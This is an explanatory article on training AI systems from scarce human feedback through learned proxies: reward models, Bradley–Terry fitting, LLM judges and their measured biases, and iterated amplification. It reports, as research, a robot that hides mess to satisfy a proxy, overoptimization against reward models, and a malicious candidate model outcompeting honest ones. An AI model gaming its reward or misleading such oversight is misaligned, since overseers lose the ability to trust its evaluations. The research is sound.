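# Learning from a scarce human teacher and a learned model of that teacher

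## A costly human, a cheap model of the human, and a learner

Learning from a scarce human teacher means training an AI system on a person's judgement when that person can supply only a small part of the judgements the training needs. Developers usually collect a limited number of answers from the person and train a model to predict the person's answers in other cases. The system then learns mostly from these predictions, which can be produced in much larger numbers. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the accepted recipe for language models around the release of ChatGPT took this approach, using a learned model of human preferences as the target in the last training stage. Recipes have since added many more stages.

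### The three parties

Suppose a newspaper wants a language model to summarise its articles, and one editor's judgement is the standard. To grade a summary, she reads the article, checks the summary against it and gives a mark out of 100, which takes about ten minutes. Two hundred grades take her most of a working week. Training the language model requires something like 100,000, which would take her more than eight years. So the newspaper trains a small model on her 200 grades to predict her grade for each new summary, and trains the language model on those predictions.

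The figure of 100,000 is realistic. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments. When every grade came straight from the expert, training ran to the order of 100,000 graded outputs. (Their "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person, which is how they could afford the comparison.)

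The editor is the human teacher, H. For an article x and a summary y, H(x, y) is the grade she would give, whether or not anyone asks her. The small model is the proxy, Ĥ, with the hat that statisticians put on an estimate, and Ĥ(x, y) is its prediction of her grade. The writing system is the learner. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses outputs, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes summary y for article x. A label is any single piece of feedback, from the editor or from the proxy. In this notation the newspaper wants a policy with

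high average H(x, y), for y drawn from π,

and it trains for

high average Ĥ(x, y), for y drawn from π.

The substitution does no harm where Ĥ and H agree. But the 200 grades cover summaries the system wrote early on, and its summaries change as it trains.

### How each model learns

The proxy learns by supervised learning. It receives summaries as inputs and the editor's grades as the right outputs, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its own outputs are close to the right ones. Imitation learning applies the same procedure to behaviour. If the editor had written 200 summaries instead of grading 200, the writing system could have learned to imitate them.

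In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to do what earned more reward. It needs no model answer. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It is rewarded for keeping the room near 70°F, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. For the writing system, a trial is one whole summary, and the reward is the number that Ĥ outputs. A proxy that scores outputs in this way is called a reward model.

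The learner seldom trains on reward alone. It starts as a competent language model, and developers subtract a penalty that grows as it drifts from that start, so that it does not chase the proxy's score too far. The measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. With π₀ for the starting policy, and following the formula in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

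where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Take a starting policy that writes half its summaries as prose and half as bullet points, and ignore every other difference. A policy that has not changed has a divergence of 0. One that writes prose 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and at 99 per cent the figure is 0.64. Swapping the two policies gives a different number, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The full training objective is then to maximise

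average Ĥ(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is a number the developers choose. A large β keeps the learner close to where it started.

### Where the problem came from

Paul Christiano posed the problem for AI alignment in blog posts from 2015 and 2016, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes the project's subject as systems that act as a human operator would have acted if involved.

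Arbital's *Efficient feedback* is the post most relevant to the editor's problem (Arbital was a website that carried the blog). Its example is a question-answering system. People can write a database of model answers once, and any number of systems can then train on it. Christiano objected that a system trained this way has to answer as a human would, rather than in whatever way it can. It won't learn to admit ignorance of a common-sense fact that a person would know, or to use stiff, formulaic wording when that is its clearest option. Nor will it do better than the human reviewers in areas it finds easy. Grading the system's own answers removes these limits, but each grade applies to only one answer by one system. A new system gives different answers, and so does the same system a week later, so people have to keep grading. He proposed training an evaluator to predict the ratings, in parallel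 with the system that learns from it. He also pointed to two established research fields: active learning, which picks the most informative cases to ask about, and semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data. A companion post, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, applies the idea to decisions. A machine consults a person with a tiny probability, say 0.001 per cent, and in every case acts on its prediction of what the person would have told it.

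*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to a wider audience under the name "scalable oversight". Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether dirt is visible. A robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess. The paper suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

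The paper also formalises the task as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea it credits to an informal essay by Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but its performance on all of them counts. The episodes with visible rewards may be picked at random, or the agent may choose when to ask. The paper proposes starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and showing the reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes. Finn, Yu and colleagues presented an early algorithm in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, and the Future of Life Institute described it as the first tractable one for the problem.

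The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Then the human's answer may be wrong, however long she spends on it. The editor has the older problem, since her answers are good but there are too few of them. Ye and Benton also work on the older problem, where people can still judge each output but models produce outputs far faster than anyone can judge them.

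### What the proxy copies

"A model of the editor" can mean several things, depending on what she supplied. The most literal kind copies her actions by learning from summaries she wrote and predicting what she would write next. A learner trained to match this model has the limits of imitation that Christiano described.

Another kind of model predicts which of two summaries she would prefer. According to the Arbital post on feedback, an advantage of comparisons over absolute marks is that the question "which of these is better?" stays the same as the writing system improves. With absolute marks, someone has to keep adjusting the scale, because a summary that once deserved 80 becomes ordinary.

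A proxy can also learn to copy the expert's reasons along with the grades, writing out an assessment before it gives a number. Ye and Benton trained one proxy on the expert's scores without the comments, using as much expert data as they gave any proxy trained on full assessments. Within 200 training steps of each update, the learner reached overoptimization, where the proxy's score still rises while the expert's verdict gets worse. Overoptimization took much longer to appear with proxies trained on full assessments. Given the same amount of data, a proxy trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. For the newspaper, this would make the editor's marginal notes worth keeping even though the training uses only a number. I would not rely on this too heavily, since the comparison covers one small model and one or two runs per method, and a language model's long,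 explicit reasons may be easier for another language model to learn from than an editor's brief notes.

Finally, the proxy may answer sub-questions, such as whether the date is right or whether each quotation appears in the article. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists such task decomposition among the main ways to oversee complex work. It depends on the task having parts that can be checked separately. Dates and quotations can be, but judging whether a summary is fair to the person it describes may require reading the whole summary.

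### Four things that "outperforming" can mean

Researchers often report that a learner outperformed its teacher, which can mean at least four things. The learner may be more accurate than the proxy that labelled its data. It may beat an identical learner trained only on the same few human labels, a comparison that tests whether the proxy was worth building. It may do the task better than the human teacher. Or it may match a learner trained on unlimited human labels.

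The comparison with the proxy makes sense only if both do the same job. The writing system is a language model, so it can judge summaries as well as write them. Show both models the same pairs and count how often each picks the summary the editor prefers. For the remaining comparisons the measure can be the editor's average grade for what each party writes. With invented figures:

| Benchmark | Learner | Compared with | Reached? |
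|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's accuracy | 74% of pairs | Proxy: 70% of pairs | Yes |
| Same few human labels alone | Grade 62 | Writing system trained on the 200 grades only: 55 | Yes |
| Human at the task | Grade 62 | Editor's own summaries: 75 | No |
| Unlimited human labels | Grade 62 | Writing system trained on 100,000 of her grades: 80 | No |

Small changes to the figures show that the result in one row does not determine the result in another. If training on the 200 grades alone had produced summaries worth 65, the learner would still judge better than the proxy, but the newspaper would have done better without the proxy. If the learner had picked the right summary in only 68 per cent of pairs, it would judge worse than the proxy, but its summaries would still beat those of the system trained on 200 grades. If the editor judged well but wrote hurriedly, her own summaries might be worth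 60. The learner would then beat her at the task but remain 18 points below what her unlimited grading could have achieved. If she were a gifted writer whose summaries earned 90, a learner could reach the full 80 possible with unlimited grading and still write worse than she does.

To beat the human, a system must also be judged by a standard that she can fall short of. If quality is defined as the grade she gives, no system can grade better than she does, though it can write better than she does.

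Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, folded two of the benchmarks into one number, the performance gap recovered:

(learner − proxy) / (ceiling − proxy),

where the ceiling is the same learner trained on correct labels. A value above 0 means that the learner beat the proxy, and a value of 1 means that it lost nothing by learning from one. In the example, with a ceiling of 90 per cent of pairs, the learner scores 0.2. In their experiments, now three years old, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 per cent with an extra term in its training objective. It recovered much less when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot answers. So the learner beat the proxy and fell short of the ceiling. The formula has no place for a learner trained on the few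 correct labels alone, so a good score does not show that the proxy earned its keep.

Ye and Benton use the same name for a different fraction. They measure the gap from the learner before training, not from the proxy. If the newspaper's system wrote summaries worth 50 before training, the learner in the table has recovered 40 per cent of the gap by their measure. Any positive figure means only that training helped.

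The comparison with training on few labels alone is older. Amodei and colleagues proposed ignoring the unlabelled episodes and training on the rest as the baseline for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) studied the comparison in image classification, adding growing numbers of cheap, unreliable labels to a set of good ones. This baseline can be surprisingly weak. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 230 human comparisons of summaries. A judge model then preferred its output to a reference summary 20 per cent of the time, down from 41 per cent before training. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the original level. A learner could therefore beat this baseline and still be worse than it was before training, so the comparison should also include the untrained system.

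Their results on general helpfulness also differ between this benchmark and the one with unlimited labels. At equal budgets, model-made data always did at least as well as human data, because the same money bought far more of it. The gains from model-made data then levelled off, and with about 10,000 human examples, two of the three models beat the best result from model-made data. This matches the editor's case only loosely, because the model that labelled the data had not learned from those human labels, and the two datasets differed in their conversations as well as their labels.

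A learner can match the results of unlimited expert labels with far fewer of them. Ye and Benton repeatedly retrained the proxy on fresh expert grades, and recovered the whole gap for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model planning experiments, with a tenth of the grades. For the smaller story-writing model, a twentieth of the grades recovered about 80 per cent. These results are strong, but the gap doesn't include the expert's own stories or plans, so they don't show whether the learner beat the expert at the task. Even the method that used the fewest expert grades on the story-writing model needed some 3,000, fifteen times as many as the editor can give, and it recovered about a third of the gap.

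## Building the proxy from human judgements

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of 100, so developers more often show a person two outputs and ask which is better. A reward model turns these choices into scores. For the newspaper, the procedure would run like this:

1. The writing system produces two summaries, A and B, of the same article.
2. The editor picks the better one.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model, r, until its scores fit the choices she has made so far.
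4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writing system so that its summaries score higher under r.

The loop then starts again with summaries from the changed system.

The third step needs a link between scores and choices, since the editor never states a score. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. To fit r, training minimises the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

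### One update, worked through

Take a toy reward model with two weights:

r = a × (length in hundreds of words) + b × (number of factual errors).

It starts with a = 0.25 and b = 0, so it rewards length and ignores errors. Summary A has 100 words and no errors. Summary B has 300 words and two errors. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.75, and the model puts the chance that the editor prefers A at σ(−0.5), or 38 per cent. She picks A. The loss is −log 0.38 = 0.97, and each weight changes by

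step size × (1 − P) × (feature of A − feature of B).

With a step size of 0.1, both weights fall by 0.1 × 0.62 × 2 = 0.124. The new values are a = 0.126 and b = −0.124.

| Summary | Words | Errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| B | 300 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| C (never shown) | 300 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The model's predicted chance is now 50 per cent, and the loss is down to 0.69. The chosen summary's score has fallen, but this does no harm because B's fell further. More worryingly, the score of C, a long and accurate summary the editor has never seen, has halved. Her one choice could not show whether she disliked B's length or its errors, so the update penalised both equally. A pair of summaries of equal length would have changed only b. A real reward model is a neural network that has millions or billions of weights and learns its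 own features, but the same ambiguity arises. If the summaries she likes happen to be short, the model can learn to reward shortness.

### The 2017 demonstration

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this loop could train deep neural networks with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the learner's interactions with its environment. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two. The learner never saw the true reward, such as the points in a game, which the researchers used only to measure the result.

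With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the learner nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons that a program answered from the true reward, it did slightly better than the learner trained on that reward directly. A learned reward can apparently be easier to learn from than the real one, because it rewards behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. The researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved useful.

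Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were more mixed. On Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car and random play seldom overtakes one. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the learner improved a good deal but never matched training on the true score, even with the program's flawless answers. On Q*bert, the learner failed to clear the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

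The method matters most where no true reward exists. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, for example, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons made in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also had to allow for human mistakes. Suppose r scores one clip 6 points higher than the other, but the person picks the lower-scoring clip. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of 0.25 per cent and a loss of 6, so a single mistaken answer can change the weights a lot. They assumed instead that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which raises the probability to about 5 per cent and halves the loss.

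They estimate that 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The editor needs ten minutes for each judgement, so 5,500 would take her more than 900 hours. Her proxy therefore has to start with some idea of what a good summary is.

### A proxy that is told the standard in words

A general language model has that head start, so developers can describe the standard to it and ask for a verdict without any comparisons. Researchers call a model used this way a large language model (LLM) judge, and its verdicts AI feedback.

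Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful. They started with an assistant already trained with human feedback to be helpful, and had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers. A model trained on the rewrites produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. For each pair, a language model received the conversation, one of 16 written principles picked at random, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

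The researchers used the probability that the judge gave each letter as the label, so if A got 70 per cent, the label was 0.7. The Bradley–Terry formula works for such labels without modification, and for a label of 0.7 the best-fitting gap in score is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant trained on them became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which caps the gap at 0.41, worked better.

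These labels replaced only the human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and fitted one reward model to both. Crowdworkers then found the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The comparison somewhat favours the written principles, because these crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, while the older human labels had tended to reward them.

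Developers have since made the written standards more specific. A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, whereas a rubric lists criteria for a particular one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric's reward as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the judge's score for output y on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The editor might give 3 points if every quotation appears in the article, 2 if the first sentence contains the main news, and 1 if the summary stays under 150 words. A short summary with accurate quotations and a dull opening would earn 4 out of 6.

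This arrangement doesn't require a separate reward model, since the judge's total can serve as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model also wrote the rubrics. It read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run that used criteria written by experts, with an average of 7.44 per prompt across 402 prompts. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The learner improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still didn't meet some criteria about content and facts.

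The choice of judge still matters when the rubric is fixed. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one. Giving confident judges more weight and discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any individual judge on both final tests.

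### How a general judge differs from a model of one person

A reward model fitted to the editor's choices learns its standard entirely from those choices. A prompted judge already has a standard from its own training, and her instructions can only adjust it. So the judge will be most wrong where her taste is unusual and she has not managed to put it into words.

To study what such differences in taste consist of, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs, with 57.6 per cent agreement on the overall judgement and 92.8 per cent on attributes. The editor and a general judge would therefore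 probably agree about which summary has more detail and disagree about how much that detail matters. An important exception was factual accuracy, on which judges who picked different winners agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time.

Some preferences may be harder for a general judge to recover. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, studied PRISM, a set of preferences from people in many countries. They grouped people by location and age and compared a model's internal responses to the answers each group had chosen or rejected. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its responses to the two kinds of answer were distinct on average. Afterwards the distinction was much weaker or gone, although the same training made it stronger on standard preference datasets. This suggests that a model trained as an assistant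 may be a poor judge for people whose tastes differ from those it was trained on. It is indirect evidence for the editor's case, since the study concerns groups and does not test the assistant's verdicts on their choices.

### Fitting the judge with few labels

Developers can adapt a general judge to a person in several ways. Changing the prompt takes the fewest resources: they add instructions, a rubric or examples of the person's verdicts. Fine-tuning continues the judge's training on the person's labels and changes its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular variant that needs fewer resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and train a very small model on its outputs.

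Cao and colleagues tested a method of this last kind. They kept the judge's 87 attribute verdicts for each pair and learned only how much each attribute should count, using the same σ formula as the toy reward model. Their labels came from 17 datasets. Averaged over four judges, agreement with the labels on new pairs was:

| Method | 256 labels per dataset | All 35,156 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched judge | 67.1% | 67.1% |
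| LoRA fine-tuning | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| Reweighted attributes | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Rubric of six attributes in the prompt | not tested | 69.1% |

Fine-tuning on few labels produced no gain on average, while reweighting gained three points. With all the labels, fine-tuning performed best for three of the four judges. The rubric result overstates how well prompting works, because the researchers used every label to choose the six attributes. Some of the labels also came from AI systems or benchmarks, so the study measures how well a judge can learn a given standard, whether or not it comes from a person.

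### Reading the judge's internal states

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. When the model acts as a judge, its verdict comes from the last layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and leaves the judge unchanged. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, used probes to test whether a judge's activations still contain the information needed for the right verdict when it gives the wrong one.

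Their most direct comparison used Mistral-Small, a judge with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. For each pair they estimated which answer the judge leaned towards at every layer, and averaged the estimates over both orders of presentation. They then fitted one weight per layer and a constant, 41 numbers in all, to 3,349 human-labelled pairs. They also fine-tuned all of the judge's weights on the same labels, and tested everything on 590 other pairs:

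| Test pairs | Untouched judge | Fine-tuned judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 590 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |
| 225 about safety | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| 365 others | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.781 |

The probe's lead over the untouched judge is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). The fine-tuned judge's poor total comes entirely from the safety pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard recipe without tuning it, and they do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

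By contrast, in their second experiment, LoRA fine-tuning with only 256 labels reached an average accuracy of 0.724 across four judges and three benchmarks, compared with 0.634 for the probe and 0.550 for the untouched judges. About 85 per cent of LoRA's total gain came from one benchmark, LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 0.437 to 0.881. On JudgeBench it fell slightly, from 0.547 to 0.537. These uneven results weaken the apparent contradiction with *JudgeProfile*, where fine-tuning on 256 labels per dataset brought no gain.

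LLMBar is unusual because its designers made the more attractive answer the worse one. Across 50 judges, verdicts on its hard pairs were right 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while a probe on the full activations was right 84.6 per cent of the time. Choosing the shorter answer was right 79.9 per cent of the time, so, as with summary C, a probe could do well by learning about length. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, against 50.7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts left out, but much of the probe's success on LLMBar came from surface features.

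This pattern also shows when a probe is worth trying. Across eight benchmarks, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the better length alone predicted the human choice, the more the probe improved on the judge's verdict (rank correlation 0.90). Where length predicted little, averaging the judge's verdicts from both answer orders worked about as well as the probe and needed no labels. Probes gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. A probe fitted to one benchmark also usually failed on others, so the editor would have to label the kind of summaries the proxy will grade.

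Using a better judge can improve accuracy more than using a better fitting method. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When prompted as a judge, that model was no better than chance. The probe reached 75.3 per cent on the Nectar dataset and 62.1 per cent on UltraFeedback. A related model with 14 billion parameters, prompted as a judge and given no labels, reached 89.9 and 71.2 per cent. The probe did better on HH-RLHF, a set of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, scoring 57.7 per cent against the large model's 47.2. People agree with each other on only about 63 per cent of those pairs, so the probe's accuracy was close to the highest that could be expected.

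Simple corrections to a judge's output can also bring its spread of ratings much closer to that of people. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) measured the difference between the two spreads on a scale where 0 means identical. The uncorrected judge averaged 0.565 over 14 benchmarks. Learning a correction to its output probabilities reduced this to 0.377, and learning to adjust its activations reduced it to 0.352. The output correction therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement without access to the model's activations.

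This suggests that the newspaper should start with the strongest general judge it can afford and the editor's own rubric, then use her labels to make a small correction. However, she would have trouble telling which correction worked best. If she set aside 50 of 200 comparisons for testing, a measured accuracy of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in these studies.

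### Measured biases

Many of a judge's errors are systematic, which makes them matter more than random errors would. Some come from the prompt that was meant to teach the judge the standard. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a judge four worked examples before it marked answers to questions about videos as right or wrong. They kept the answers fixed and changed the examples. When three of the four example verdicts were "yes", the judge accepted 86.0 per cent of answers on one dataset, where people accepted 56.5 per cent, and 83.0 per cent on a second, where people accepted 63.5 per cent. When three were "no", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within two points of the human rate on both datasets.

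| Example verdicts | Judge accepts, dataset 1 (people: 56.5%) | Judge accepts, dataset 2 (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes" and the examples pushed it further. The study used one small judge (8 billion parameters) and only one set of examples with a majority of "yes". That set also contained a different mix of question types, although a check with single examples pointed in the same direction. An editor who pasted in a few of her favourite summaries could make the same mistake. It is easy to avoid by using as many rejections as approvals and averaging over several sets of examples.

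Judges also respond to the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict for 31.5 to 50.4 per cent of pairs on JudgeBench and 17.2 to 37.9 per cent on MT-Bench, an easier set for these judges. Repeating 100 comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts, so randomness does not explain the flips.

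Averaging over both answer orders cancels the preference for the first answer but can expose a preference for the longer one. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, averaging raised mean accuracy over eight benchmarks from 0.577 to 0.625. It lowered accuracy on LLMBar's hard pairs from 0.483 to 0.456, because the position preference had partly masked the length preference.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges for twelve biases. They took pairs of answers that people had already judged and added an irrelevant attraction to the worse answer, such as extra length, confident wording or a citation. For other biases they changed the setting, for instance by stating that 90 per cent of people preferred the worse answer. These changes turned 10.2 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 42.4 per cent for Prometheus-7B, a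 model fine-tuned for judging. General models prompted to judge were usually less easily swayed than these specialists. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. They also overstate the bias even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The changes turned 384 of its correct verdicts wrong but also turned 291 wrong verdicts right, so many of the flips were probably close calls that could have gone either way.

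Reward models fitted to human choices have these weaknesses too, and an ordinary accuracy test can miss them. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama 3.1 language models. Their accuracy on unaltered pairs was 83.1 and 83.0 per cent. With the attractions added, the first lost 23.3 per cent of its correct verdicts and the second lost 11.4 per cent.

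## Using the proxy to answer in the human's place

A proxy can also replace the person in a longer procedure, making the decisions she would have made. This is useful when a task is too large for her to grade the result. Suppose the newspaper wants a summary of a 3,000-page public inquiry. The editor cannot check the summary in ten minutes, but she can split the job into questions (what did each witness say, which findings are new?), read short answers and combine them. A single summary might need dozens of these decisions, so the newspaper would want a model to make most of them.

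### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method on this idea and called it iterated amplification. Call the learner X. The person, H, receives a question, puts sub-questions to X, and composes an answer from X's replies. H with X's help should do better than X alone, so X can learn from the combination. Four processes run in parallel:

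1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question and final answer.
2. Supervised learning trains a proxy, the "human predictor" H′, to make the decisions H made in those records.
3. H′ takes over from H and answers far more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on these questions and final answers, and learns to answer directly, without the sub-questions.

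X's replies are random at first, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions with its help, and the process repeats. H′ needs continual retraining because the replies it uses change as X improves.

In one test task, X is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to predict where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find where item 5 is after eight shuffles, H′ first generates a question about where it is after four, and X outputs position 31. H′ then generates a question about where an item starting at position 31 is after four more shuffles, and X outputs position 12. X is then trained to answer the original question with 12 in one step. After that, H′ can split a question about sixteen shuffles into two questions about eight. H′ needs so little data because it only has to learn this halving rule.

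| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Follow an item through repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Find the root of the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Supervised learning on correct answers took tens of millions of examples to learn the same tasks. Iterated amplification reached similar performance with somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. X used each generated answer about ten times, so there were probably millions of generated answers, compared with thousands of calls to H.

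No person took part, however. H was a hand-written program that split each question by a fixed rule. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that a real human would have introduced complications, and that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information. The experiment shows that training can remain stable when the learner's target keeps changing and no correct answers are available. But as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no evidence that people can split interesting tasks this way, or that a model could learn how they do it.

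The training signal for the fourth process is also open. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compared imitating the combined system's answers with using that system's approval as a reward. He thought reinforcement learning could help where human demonstrations were poor, and might let the system learn to split problems better than people do. It could also take the system further from anything the demonstrators did.

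Eight years on, the question about real tasks is unsettled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as open which tasks can be usefully split and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human splitting is hard to extend to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger model to do it. That would save human time but give up part of the purpose of H′, because the 2018 design has no written standard for a good answer and relies on how the person divides the question and weighs the replies.

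### Accurate answers, wrong combinations

Even if H′ predicted a person's individual answers well, a procedure built from many such predictions could still go wrong. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, showed this for HCH, an idealised version of amplification in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

In her example, H answers 0 to one question and 1 to another, but the model cannot tell which way round. A newspaper version might be "Should the date go in the first sentence?" and "Should it go in the last?", with 1 for yes. The editor wants the date exactly once, so her two answers always add up to 1. The proxy has no idea which place she prefers. Its best prediction for each question is a 50 per cent chance of yes, and it draws the two answers independently:

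| Sum of the answers | Editor | Proxy | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1/4 | No date |
| 1 | always | 1/2 | One date |
| 2 | never | 1/4 | Date twice |

Half the summaries break a rule that the editor never breaks, even though the proxy had enough information to infer it. Testing one question at a time cannot reveal the fault, because a model that accounts for the link between the answers makes the same prediction for each question alone. To tell the two models apart, someone has to ask the editor both questions. For a procedure that combines hundreds of answers, such tests take a lot of the editor's time, and Taylor gave up on predicting large procedures in this way.

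She still thought the procedure could be useful if people stopped treating it as a prediction. It resembles a committee of near-copies of the editor, each with slightly different tastes drawn from the model's uncertainty about the editor. One copy likes the date at the start and another at the end. If the model has learned the editor's tastes well, the copies differ little and should be able to work together. She reported that Christiano was also optimistic about the committee and pessimistic about exact prediction.

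Even a good committee accumulates errors. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and one bad answer spoils the result, a procedure with ten answers fails almost 10 per cent of the time. Asking three copies of the proxy each time and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per answer to about 0.03 per cent if the copies fail independently. But if the proxy gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help with the date either, because each copy still has an even chance of being wrong.

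Taylor later also doubted her argument's starting assumption, that the proxy could come close to a good prediction on every question by using a query rule that consults the person whenever credible candidate models disagree. The rule might need too much human data. It also assumes that one candidate always draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence, which no system with limited computing power can do. A malicious candidate could concentrate its computing power on a few questions, outperform the honest candidates there and get them discarded.

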